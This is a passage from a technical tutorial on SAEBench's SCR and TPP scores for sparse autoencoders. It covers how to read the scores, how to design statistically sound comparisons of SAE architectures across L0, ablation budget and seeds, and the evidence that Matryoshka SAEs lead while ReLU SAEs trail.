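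The formula printed in the 2024 paper has the same reversed sign, and it has a maximum where SAEBench has a mean. Taken literally, it would compare only two cells of the matrix. Since the changes in accuracy are negative, the maximum picks the smallest drop in each group, which is 0.12 on the diagonal and 0.00 off it, for a score of −0.12. Correcting the sign but keeping the maximum would compare the largest drops, $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$. Neither version measures how well the SAE separates the classes on average.

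Gupte and colleagues give the formula with means and the correct sign, as above. Chanin also describes the score correctly, as the drop on the targeted probe minus the average drop on the others, but says that the Bias in Bios test uses four professions, while SAEBench lists five. His scores match the published ones to within 0.012, so this is probably another error in the description, like the one about how SCR selects latents.

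### Reading the scale

TPP is measured in raw accuracy, so a score of 0.14 means that ablation lowered the targeted probes' accuracy by 14 percentage points more than the other probes' accuracy. Unlike SCR, TPP does not measure the fraction of the possible effect that the SAE achieved.

The score's practical ceiling is below 0.5. Suppose half the test texts belong to the targeted class and the probe starts at 95% accuracy. If ablation removes everything the probe relied on, the probe gives the same answer to every text and is right half the time, so its accuracy falls by 0.45. If the other probes are undamaged, the score is also 0.45. The worked example's 0.14 would be 31% of that ceiling. Readers can convert a published score this way only if the probes' starting accuracies are published too.

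At small ablation budgets, scores are close to zero even for a working SAE. Chanin's averages for the 16k Gemma Scope SAE were:

| Latents ablated (N) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.400 |

The score of 0.400 is close to the ceiling, but reaching it took 500 latents, about four times as many as this SAE activates on an average token. At N = 10, the targeted probes' accuracy fell by less than four points more than the other probes' did. When Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder directions, the SAE scored 0.004 at N = 10, compared with 0.046 for the intact SAE in the same set of runs. That gap is only about four points, and repeated runs of TPP vary a lot at small N.

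The same SAE scored 0.287 on SCR at N = 10. Some of the difference arises because SCR divides by the accuracy gap between the biased and oracle probes. If that gap were 0.31, as in the earlier example of professors and nurses, a score of 0.287 would correspond to a gain of about nine percentage points in accuracy.

The rest may come from how far each probe's output has to move. A TPP probe's accuracy changes only when an output crosses zero. If the accountant probe outputs 5 on a biography and the ten ablated latents contributed 3 of that, the output falls to 2. The answer is still right, so removing more than half of the evidence adds nothing to the score. In the texts that matter for SCR, the two labels conflict, so gender and profession push the biased probe in opposite directions. Its output may already be near zero, and removing a small part of one signal can change the answer.

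This also makes TPP scores hard to compare between language models. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights, and the SAEs for the random model scored higher on TPP. They warn against reading this as a flaw in the test, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. Lower starting accuracy alone can't explain the higher scores, since it leaves the probes less accuracy to lose. More likely, the weaker probes' outputs were closer to zero, so a small ablation changed more answers. Whatever the cause, the scores are comparable only between SAEs trained on the same model and tested with the same probes.

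### Completeness and isolation

Karvonen and colleagues designed SCR and TPP to test completeness and isolation. Completeness means that a small set of latents captures the whole concept. Isolation means that different concepts have different latents, so removing one concept leaves the others intact. In TPP, the drop in the targeted probe's accuracy measures completeness, and the drop in the other probes' accuracy measures the lack of isolation.

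An SAE can have one property without the other. Imagine an SAE that stores most of what it represents about all five professions in a few shared latents for professional qualifications and office work. Ablating the top ten for accountants wrecks the accountant probe, so the set is complete, but it also wrecks the other four. A different SAE might have 50 narrow accounting latents, for terms like "audit", "tax return" and "CPA", none of which matter to the other probes. Those latents are isolated, but any ten of them hold only part of the concept. With invented numbers:

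| SAE | N | Targeted drop | Off-target drop | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shared latents | 50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Split latents | 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Split latents | 50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

At N = 10, the two SAEs get the same score for opposite reasons. Reporting the two average drops separately would show the difference. So would ablating more latents, which helps the SAE that splits the concept but can't separate professions that share latents.

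Zero-ablation is a demanding test of completeness because it removes only what the chosen latents contributed. Other SAEBench tests use stronger interventions. In the unlearning test, where the goal is to suppress a model's knowledge of biology, the experimenter sets latents to large negative values whenever they fire, so a few latents can change the model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many more. The SAE with 50 accounting latents might pass a test like that, but it would do badly on TPP at N = 10.

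Off-target damage is weaker evidence about the SAE, because some of it can come from the probes. The attorney probe may have learned to treat accounting vocabulary as a sign that someone is not an attorney. Ablating latents that encode only the accountant class removes that sign, so the probe may misclassify some accountants as attorneys. If half of the attorney probe's test texts are attorneys and the rest are an even mix of the other four classes, accountants make up an eighth of the set. Misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, even though the SAE had separated the two professions.

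### SAEs that do well on one score and badly on the other

TPP uses mutually exclusive classes, since each text has exactly one label, whereas SCR uses labels that can occur together in any combination, such as gender and profession. An SAE can therefore separate professions well without separating profession from gender. Suppose it has one latent for male professors, another for female professors, and similar pairs for every other profession. Ablating both professor latents would remove the profession without affecting the probes for other professions, so the SAE would do well on TPP, which has no gender probe. It would do badly on SCR, because removing gender would require ablating latents that also carry profession.

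Conversely, when gender is the label to remove, an SAE with one clean gender latent could score well on SCR even if its latents did not separate the professions. SCR does not ablate latents for the intended label unless they also rank high for the spurious one, and any profession information that the SAE did not represent stays in the vector as part of the reconstruction error. TPP would expose this weakness because it ablates latents for every class in turn.

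Ablation raises SCR only if it makes the biased probe more accurate, so the information about the intended label must survive, whereas it raises TPP if it damages the targeted probe more than the others. TPP can therefore favour SAEs with many active latents. In the 2024 experiments, when Karvonen and colleagues left out the language-model filter, an untrained ReLU SAE with about 9,000 latents active per token did relatively well on TPP.

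## Designing a comparison: matched SAEs, ablation budget and repeated runs

If an untrained SAE can do well on TPP by having thousands of active latents, a comparison of architectures has to match the SAEs on L0 and any other factor besides architecture that affects the scores. Any remaining difference has to exceed the noise from both evaluation and training. Training adds noise because two runs of the same recipe produce different SAEs.

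### The SAEBench suite

Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs for SAEBench so that they could vary one property at a time:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated, p-annealing, Matryoshka |
| Width | 4k, 16k, 65k |
| Target L0 | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 |
| Model and layer | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 |
| Training data | 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection |
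| Batch size | 2,048 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, falling to zero over the last fifth of training |

Training every combination of architecture, width, target L0 and model would produce 252 SAEs. The researchers trained every SAE on the same text in the same order, so no architecture could benefit from an easier sample. They also scaled the activations to a mean squared norm of 1 during training, which helps one learning rate work across layers and models.

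Identical settings do not guarantee that every architecture is trained equally well. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than the newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their ReLU training recipe, and the new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any architecture. They believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents, so the share of dead latents in each SAE is worth checking before comparing scores. In the later suite, they initialised each decoder as the transpose of its encoder, which they found important for avoiding dead latents.

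SAEs from another project are riskier baselines. The Gemma Scope SAEs use the JumpReLU design, but Google DeepMind trained them on different text, for a different number of tokens and with a different context length. If a Gemma Scope SAE beats a TopK SAE from the SAEBench suite, any of these differences could be the reason.

A researcher with a new architecture can avoid this problem by training it with the suite's code. According to the *SAE Bench* page on PyPI, the training scripts reproduce the original SAEs deterministically. The page also points to a frozen version of the code that reproduces the paper's results, and recommends using the same evaluation batch size for all SAEs in a comparison.

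### Why one value of L0 is not enough

TPP usually rises with L0, as more latents are active, while SCR tends to be best at moderate L0. An architecture that leads at an L0 of 40 may trail at 320, so comparing architectures at a single L0 isn't enough to tell which is better. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines.

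Matching L0 values exactly is difficult because, for the four architectures with a sparsity penalty (ReLU, JumpReLU, gated and p-annealing), L0 is known only after training. The suite's highest target L0 was 640, but Karvonen and colleagues say its L0 values go up to 1,000.

Scores should therefore be compared at the measured L0. Suppose that two TopK SAEs with L0 values of 40 and 80 score 0.20 and 0.26 on SCR, and a JumpReLU SAE with a target L0 of 40 but a measured L0 of 60 scores 0.24. The JumpReLU SAE should be compared with a TopK SAE at 60, which would score about 0.235 if we interpolate on a logarithmic L0 scale. Nearly all of its 0.04 advantage over the TopK SAE at 40 therefore comes from the missed target.

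Averaging over a range of L0 doesn't remove the problem. Karvonen and colleagues plot the effect of width by averaging scores for each architecture's SAEs with L0 between 40 and 200. They warn against using that chart to compare architectures, because each architecture's L0 values are spread differently within the range.

A sweep also provides some repetition, since every L0 requires a separately trained SAE. If two architectures were equally good and the results were independent, one of them would win at all six values only about 3% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^6$). A win at one value is much weaker evidence, because six independent tests at the usual 95% level would produce at least one false difference 26% of the time. In practice the results are not fully independent, because random variation in the probes affects every SAE evaluated with them.

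### Equal tokens and unequal compute

All the SAEs in the suite were trained on 500 million tokens, but compute per token grows in proportion to width, so training a 65k SAE took about 16 times as much compute as training a 4k SAE.

The 65k SAE used more compute than the 4k SAE, but each of its latents had less training. At an L0 of 80, the average latent in the 4k SAE is active on about 9.8 million of the 500 million tokens. The 65k SAE spreads the same total activity over 16 times as many latents, so its average latent is active on only about 610,000. If the wide SAE scores higher, the extra compute may be the reason, and if it scores lower, its latents may be undertrained.

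Karvonen and colleagues evaluated checkpoints of 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs and found that many measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. This suggests that 500 million tokens is enough at 16k, but they caution that larger SAEs may need longer training. They also released checkpoints for 65k TopK and ReLU SAEs, which anyone comparing widths can use to check whether the 65k scores had levelled off.

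### Choosing the ablation budget

N has no single standard value. Karvonen and colleagues ablated 50 latents for the main results in their 2024 paper. For the headline results of SAEBench, they chose N = 20 because a person could realistically inspect that many latents. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) also uses N = 20 for both scores. Chanin treats N = 10 as canonical, so his warnings about the benchmark's "canonical settings" refer to a smaller budget than the one in SAEBench's main charts.

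The choice of N greatly affects published scores. Chanin's average SCR score for one Gemma Scope SAE was 0.174 at N = 10 and 0.263 at N = 20. Comparing the first score with another SAE's score at N = 20 would show a large gap that had nothing to do with the SAEs.

The number of latents ablated, N, matters less for ranking architectures, within limits. Karvonen and colleagues found that relative differences between architectures stayed consistent from N = 5 to N = 50 on the 65k Gemma SAEs, but not at N = 500. At N = 500, the experimenter ablates far more latents than a person could inspect, probably including many with only a weak link to the concept. Chanin also found that SAE rankings were inconsistent between low and high budgets.

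Edits with the same N can differ in size. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which uses TPP to compare an SAE with a catalogue of concepts found without training one, points out that TPP is a difference between accuracy drops, not a ratio, so it favors the method that changes the activation more. If one SAE's top 20 latents remove twice as much of the vector as another's, it may score higher without isolating the concept any better. Reporting the average length of the removed vector next to the score would help readers spot this.

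Experimenters should choose the ablation budget for their headline result before seeing the results, and report the other budgets too. The evaluation produces scores for at least six values of N, so someone who chooses afterwards could pick the most flattering score.

### Reseed noise

SAEBench's evaluations are meant to be deterministic, so rerunning one with the same seed should give the same score. Measuring noise therefore takes different seeds, which can change the texts the probes see and how their training turns out. Chanin evaluated one 65k Gemma Scope SAE from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five seeds, turning off activation caching so that nothing carried over between runs. The SAE was the same each time, so the spread in scores comes entirely from the evaluation.

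The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. The threshold, 3.93 standard deviations, is the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level.

| N | SCR | SCR threshold | TPP | TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.114 ± 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.174 ± 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.025 ± 0.010 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.263 ± 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.045 ± 0.016 | 0.063 |
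| 50 | 0.349 ± 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.094 ± 0.021 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.364 ± 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.157 ± 0.022 | 0.086 |
| 500 | 0.351 ± 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.345 ± 0.010 | 0.039 |

SCR is fairly precise at the usual budgets. At N = 20, a second SAE's score would have to differ from this one's by about 12% for a single run of each to show a difference. TPP is much noisier relative to its score. At both N = 10 and N = 20, the difference needed is larger than the score itself, so another SAE would have to score more than twice as high to be reliably better.

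### The smallest difference two runs can establish

The multiplier of 3.93 comes from a t-test. Let $\sigma$ be the true standard deviation of a score across seeds, and suppose it is the same for both SAEs. If the experimenter evaluates SAEs A and B once each with independent seeds, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_A - S_B) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

The difference therefore has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With a known $\sigma$, the 95% threshold would be $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$. But Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs, which could be well off. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for that uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

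$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR at N = 10, $s$ is 0.008 and the threshold is 0.031. For TPP at N = 50, $s$ is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083.

Suppose two SAEs, run once each, score 0.20 and 0.24 on SCR at N = 10. The gap of 0.04 exceeds the 0.031 needed, so the experimenter can accept that the second SAE scores higher. If they instead score 0.10 and 0.14 on TPP at N = 50, the gap is again 0.04 but falls short of the 0.083 needed, so the experimenter can't tell from these two runs which SAE is better on TPP.

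Gaps of this size occur between runs of a single SAE. The SAEBench team published an SCR score of 0.344 for the 16k Gemma Scope SAE at N = 500, while Chanin's average over five runs was 0.302.

Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. If the experimenter runs each SAE $R$ times and compares the averages, Chanin's formula becomes

$$|\Delta|_R^* = t_{0.025,\,2R-2}\; s\sqrt{2/R}$$

His paper gives the resulting multipliers as roughly 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, but these do not follow from the formula. The correct values are

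$$R = 3:\quad 2.776 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 2.27 \qquad\qquad R = 5:\quad 2.306 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.46$$

The printed values match the formula with the factor $\sqrt{2}$ left out, which would be right for comparing an average with a fixed number but not for comparing two averages. The error matters in practice:

| Runs per SAE | Multiplier | SCR, N = 10 | TPP, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
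| 1 | 3.93 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.012 | 0.031 |

In the TPP example, a gap of 0.04 would still be too small to be reliable after three runs of each SAE, although it would exceed the 0.034 threshold given by the printed multiplier. If the gap stayed at 0.04 over five runs, it would be reliable.

The formula for repeated runs has $2R - 2$ degrees of freedom because the experimenter estimates $s$ from their own runs of both SAEs. One run of each isn't enough to estimate $s$, so a single-run comparison needs a value from another source.

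### Borrowed noise estimates and shared seeds

Borrowing $s$ from a different SAE can go badly wrong. Chanin repeated the five-seed test on three more SAEs:

| SAE | SCR, N = 10 | SCR, N = 500 | TPP, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65k | 0.174 ± 0.008 | 0.351 ± 0.022 | 0.094 ± 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16k | 0.287 ± 0.009 | 0.302 ± 0.037 | 0.138 ± 0.025 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k | 0.128 ± 0.005 | 0.222 ± 0.060 | 0.088 ± 0.006 |
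| Llama-3.1-8B, 32k | 0.121 ± 0.006 | 0.241 ± 0.007 | 0.045 ± 0.003 |

Chanin describes the standard deviation as varying by up to about a factor of two across these SAEs and treats his thresholds as a rule of thumb. That holds for his SCR results at N = 10, but the largest standard deviation is about eight times the smallest for TPP at N = 50 and almost nine times for SCR at N = 500. The Gemma threshold of 0.083 for TPP would be much too strict for the Llama SAE, where the same calculation gives 0.012. Part of the variation may be chance, since five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Chanin calculates that the true value could be between about 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate.

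The thresholds also assume that each SAE gets its own independent seeds. If the experimenter uses the same seed for both, the two SAEs share texts and probes, and a badly trained probe may lower both scores together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two SAEs' scores across seeds. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_A - S_B) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the difference falls by 29%. The best design is therefore to run both SAEs on the same several seeds, subtract the scores seed by seed, and test whether the average difference differs reliably from zero. A single seed is not enough to estimate the noise in the difference.

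*The Signs Were Always There* reports TPP in this way, pairing the two methods on three datasets with three seeds each. That gives nine differences, and the paper reports a 95% confidence interval for each N. The nine differences are not fully independent, since each dataset appears three times. An interval that treats them as independent could be too narrow for judging how the methods would compare on a new dataset.

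### Noise from training

Even a gap that holds across many evaluation seeds shows only that two particular SAEs differ. An SAE starts from random weights, so a different training seed can produce a noticeably different set of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For an SAE with 131k latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at matched sparsity, so results for one architecture may be noisier than for the other.

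Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that differ between seeds tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions of activation space, which each SAE divides differently. These differences could still affect SCR and TPP. If one training run represents gender with five latents and another with fifteen in the same region, ablating ten removes the whole representation from the first SAE but only part of it from the second. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents individually have weak effects, so the scores may depend mostly on more stable ones.

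Chanin's audit tested the effect on the scores directly by training four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each had 32,768 latents and a $k$ of 100, and he trained each for 300 million tokens. The variants differed only in how many prefixes the training code drew at random on each step, from one to four. He trained each variant with three seeds and averaged its scores over the later checkpoints.

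The best variant was different for each of the three seeds on SCR at N = 5, 10 and 50, and on TPP at N = 10, 20 and 100. If a researcher had trained each variant only once, the apparent winner in these settings would have depended on the seed. The variant with the lowest reconstruction error, however, was the same for all three seeds.

Three different winners are weaker evidence than they seem, because if each winner were picked at random from the four variants, all three would differ 37.5% of the time ($\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{4}$). The result is consistent with scores that don't distinguish the variants, but Chanin rightly treats it as an illustration and relies on a breakdown of the variance in each score into differences between variants, between training seeds of one variant, and between checkpoints of one training run. MSE is the mean squared error of the reconstruction.

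| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SCR, N = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| TPP, N = 20 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Chanin counts a variant share between 10% and 20% as weak evidence of a real difference, which would include the 15% observed for SCR at N = 20. He based that range on a simulation in which every score varied independently. But checkpoints from one training run are not independent when the training seed has a strong effect. Even if the four variants were equally good, averaging over three seeds would leave about a third of the seed variance in each variant's mean. For SCR at N = 20 that is about 23%, so the observed 15% is no evidence that the variants differ on this score.

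TPP at N = 10 separates the variants slightly better. Its variant share is 10%, which is 2.3 times a third of its seed share (about 4%). With four variants and three seeds, that ratio would have to exceed about 4 to be significant at the 95% level. For MSE, the seed share rounds to zero, so the variants clearly differ.

The multipliers for repeated evaluation also apply to training runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between SAEs trained with different seeds. With three training runs per architecture, the averages of two architectures must differ by about $2.27s$ to be distinguishable.

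### Signal-to-noise ratios for very different SAEs

The Matryoshka variants were close relatives, and larger differences are easier to detect. Chanin also trained a panel of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, one of each with $k = 50$ and one with $k = 100$, for 1.5 billion tokens each. He evaluated them at 28 points, including the untrained start. For every score he calculated a signal-to-noise ratio:

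$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the SAEs' average scores}}{\text{typical fluctuation between checkpoints of one SAE}}$$

The numerator and denominator both leave out the first 100 million tokens. The denominator also removes each SAE's smooth trend over training, so steady improvement doesn't count as noise. At a ratio of 1, the SAEs differ from each other about as much as one SAE fluctuates between checkpoints. Chanin considers a ratio of 2 or more comfortable.

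| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| MSE | 14.2 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| SCR, N = 50, 100 and 500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1–1.6 |

SCR at N = 10 or 20 can therefore separate SAEs as different as these, although MSE separates them far more clearly. For TPP, N = 50 or 100 works better than the usual budget of N = 10, even though repeated runs of TPP at N = 50 varied by 23% of the score. The likely explanation is that Chanin evaluated all the checkpoints with the same seed. The checkpoints would then share texts and probes, so much of the noise from reseeding would cancel, as in a paired comparison.

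These ratios overstate how well the scores can compare architectures. Chanin trained each SAE in this panel only once, so the noise doesn't include variation between training seeds. The signal also includes the difference in sparsity between $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. A high ratio shows only that a score separates SAEs consistently, not that it ranks the better one higher. Some SCR and TPP scores even fell as training went on.

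### What the runs cost

Evaluating an SAE takes little compute compared with training one. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, SCR and TPP together take about eight minutes for a 16k SAE, after 27 minutes of setup. The full set of eight evaluations takes 110 minutes per SAE, after 152 minutes of setup. The SAEBench paper also gives totals of 65 minutes per SAE and 107 minutes of setup, but these exclude RAVEL.

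A comparison of two architectures at six L0 values with three training seeds needs 36 SAEs. Chanin's SAEs took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens and 12 hours on 1.5 billion, using an H100, a much faster data-centre card. At those rates, training one SAE on 500 million tokens would take four to five hours, and training all 36 would take 144 to 180 hours. Running SCR and TPP on each SAE with five seeds would add about 26 hours at SAEBench's speeds, even if the setup were repeated for every seed.

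Evaluation may take longer than that. Chanin reports 20 to 40 minutes for each of the two tests on the faster card. By SAEBench's figures, SCR takes 28 minutes with setup and TPP should take only seven, so repeating the setup for every run could explain his time for SCR but not for TPP. His SAEs were mostly wider and he shared his machines with other users, so it is safer to time one run before planning a large comparison.

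With a smaller budget, a reasonable compromise is to train one SAE at each L0 and add more seeds at only one or two L0 values. The experimenter can estimate $s$ from those extra runs and use it to judge the gaps elsewhere in the sweep.

### Checklist

- Train every SAE on the same model, layer and tokens, and report the share of dead latents.
- Cover L0 values from 20 to 200 and compare SAEs at their measured L0.
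- When widths differ, check that the widest SAE's scores have levelled off.
- Choose N in advance. N = 10 or 20 suits SCR, and N = 50 or 100 suits TPP.
- Evaluate all SAEs with the same three to five seeds and report the paired differences.
- Estimate the noise on the SAEs being compared instead of borrowing a threshold from another model.
- Use at least three training seeds per architecture before claiming that one architecture beats another.

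## Comparing architectures

The SAEBench team compared architectures on SCR and TPP twice, in 2024 and in 2025. ReLU SAEs did worst both times. Only the 2025 comparison included Matryoshka SAEs. They did best on Gemma-2-2B, but on Pythia-160M they no longer led on SCR.

### ReLU SAEs come last

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues compared ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating up to 50 latents. They trained the ReLU and TopK SAEs themselves on 200 million tokens, with about 18,000 latents each. The JumpReLU SAEs came from Gemma Scope. On both tests, the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored clearly higher than the ReLU SAEs.

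The JumpReLU result is weak evidence about architecture, because Google DeepMind trained those SAEs for much longer and on different text. The TopK comparison is fairer, but the ReLU SAEs may have needed more training. On TPP, the TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final score after about 20 million tokens, while the ReLU SAEs took about 62 million. A poor training recipe could also have lowered the ReLU SAEs' scores, as in the first release of SAEBench, where many of their latents were dead.

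For their 2025 benchmark suite, Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens and used an improved recipe for the ReLU SAEs. At 65k latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the ReLU SAEs still scored below all six other architectures on SCR and TPP.

The ReLU SAE's lower score probably comes from its sparsity penalty rather than its encoder, because a p-annealing SAE has the same encoder and differs only in its sparsity penalty, yet it scores higher. The ReLU SAE's penalty is on the sum of activations, which shrinks latents that should be active. This shrinkage could lower SCR directly. Suppose a gender latent would need an activation of 2.0 to match the gender signal in $\mathbf{x}$, but the penalty has shrunk it to 1.5. Zero-ablation removes 1.5 times the decoder direction. The experimenter then adds back the reconstruction error, which contains the other 0.5, so a quarter of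 the signal still reaches the probe.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* puts numbers on the gap between ReLU and TopK. Its baseline SAEs have 16k or 65k latents, and half are for Pythia-160M and half for Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages at N = 20 with their standard errors:

| Architecture | SAEs averaged | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12 | 0.176 ± 0.015 | 0.021 ± 0.004 |
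| TopK | 8 | 0.311 ± 0.008 | 0.141 ± 0.037 |

The SCR gap of 0.135 is more than four times the 0.031 needed to tell two single runs apart at N = 20, and about eight times its own standard error. The TPP gap of 0.120 is nearly twice the corresponding threshold of 0.063. However, the mean TopK score on TPP has a standard error of 0.037 over eight SAEs, so the individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.10. Much of that spread probably comes from pooling two language models, whose TPP scores are not comparable.

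The SAEs in these averages are also not matched on sparsity. The TopK SAEs have an L0 of 80 or 160, while the ReLU SAEs have one of three penalty strengths, and the paper's tables don't give the resulting L0. If the ReLU SAEs are much sparser, that would explain part of the TPP gap, since TPP rises with L0. The low ranking of ReLU SAEs is still the best-supported result in this section, because it appears in three separately trained sets of SAEs and at two layers of Gemma-2-2B.

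### The size of Matryoshka's lead

Among SAEs of width 65k for Gemma-2-2B with L0 between about 40 and 200, the Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both SCR and TPP. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated and p-annealing SAEs scored between Matryoshka and ReLU. Karvonen and colleagues say these five are often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's measures, so the results don't support choosing, say, BatchTopK over JumpReLU for its SCR score.

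The most informative comparison is between Matryoshka and BatchTopK. In the suite, they share an activation rule and training data and differ mainly in Matryoshka's nested loss, so Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK is good evidence that the nested loss helps.

Karvonen and colleagues show the scores in charts and an online browser, and their paper gives only one figure for Matryoshka's lead. They report that "hierarchical" architectures, of which Matryoshka is the only one in the suite, beat the others by 30–40% on measures such as SCR and feature absorption. They don't specify whether the comparison is with the second-best architecture or a typical one, or whether the percentages are relative. A relative margin is more likely, because if the other architectures scored about 0.31, like the TopK SAEs in the table, a lead of 30 to 40 points would put Matryoshka above 0.6 with only 20 latents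 ablated.

If the lead is a relative margin over a score of 0.31, it is 0.09 to 0.12 in absolute terms, or three to four times the SCR threshold. A 30% margin exceeds that threshold whenever the rival scores above about 0.10. Reseed noise is therefore unlikely to explain the SCR lead.

Training noise is harder to rule out because the suite has only one SAE for each combination of settings. But the range from 40 to 200 contains three target L0 values (40, 80 and 160), each with its own training run. If all seven architectures were equally good and the results were independent, a single architecture would win at all three only about 2% of the time ($7 \times (1/7)^3$), so the SCR lead is probably real for this model and layer.

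Matryoshka's lead on TPP is less certain. The paper doesn't report its size, and the threshold for two single runs at N = 20 is larger than the score of 0.045 that Chanin's audit found for a 65k Gemma Scope SAE. Averaging over three L0 values would lower the threshold to about 0.036, but Matryoshka would still need to score 80% higher than an architecture at 0.045. A smaller lead could still be real, but showing that would take a paired comparison over several seeds.

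### How nested prefixes keep general concepts whole

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka SAEs do well because they learn several levels of abstraction at once, which protects general concepts from feature splitting. A numerical version of the earlier example of pigs and mammals shows how the nested loss also discourages feature absorption.

Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "mammal" and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for whatever sets pigs apart from other mammals. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. A token about a cow has the activation $\mathbf{p}$, and a token about a pig has $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. Pigs make up a share $q$ of the mammal tokens. Two latents can represent these tokens perfectly in two ways:

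| | Clean latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| "Mammal" latent | Fires on all mammals, adds $\mathbf{p}$ | Fires on all mammals except pigs, adds $\mathbf{p}$ |
| "Pig" latent | Fires on pigs, adds $\mathbf{c}$ | Fires on pigs, adds $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ |
| Active latents per mammal token | $1 + q$ | $1$ |
| Error of the whole SAE | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the "mammal" latent alone on a pig token | 1 | 2 |

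Training an ordinary SAE favours the absorbed latents, because the third row is the only part of its loss that differs between the two solutions. If the first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE contains the "mammal" latent but not the "pig" latent, the loss also includes the last row, and absorption adds an average of $q$ to the loss per mammal token.

Similarly, in an SAE with absorption, a "nurse" latent might not fire on biographies that mention intensive care, because a narrower latent represents the profession there. Ablating the "nurse" latent has no effect on those biographies, so more of the N ablated latents have to be narrower ones. If the "nurse" latent fires on every nurse's biography, ablating it removes much more of the concept. That should improve SCR scores when profession is the label to remove, and TPP scores for every class.

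The nested loss also has a cost. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated concepts together, because representing two concepts badly can give a lower error than representing one well. The first prefix in the example has this problem, since it has no "pig" latent. Suppose its "mammal" latent has an activation of 1 on every mammal and adds $\mathbf{p} + \beta\mathbf{c}$ instead of $\mathbf{p}$. The average error is then

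$$(1-q)\,\beta^2 + q\,(1-\beta)^2$$

which is smallest at $\beta = q$. If a fifth of the mammals are pigs, the best "mammal" latent is therefore part pig, with $\beta = 0.2$. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with this structure and $q = 0.2$. The latent's similarity to the specific concept came out at about a quarter of its similarity to the general one. The figure is a little above 0.2 because the encoder mixed the concepts as well, so the latent fired more strongly when both were present. Allowing for that raises the predicted ratio to 0.24.

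To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. A large movement suggests that the old latents had been representing parts of concepts that now had their own latents. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still present at 65,536. The early prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, so the architecture reduces absorption but increases hedging.

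Hedging should lower SCR. If most nurses in the SAE's training text are women, a hedged "nurse" latent may include part of the gender direction. Ablating it to remove profession would then damage gender, the label the probe is supposed to keep. Matryoshka's lead at 65k suggests this damage is smaller than the benefit of keeping general concepts in one place.
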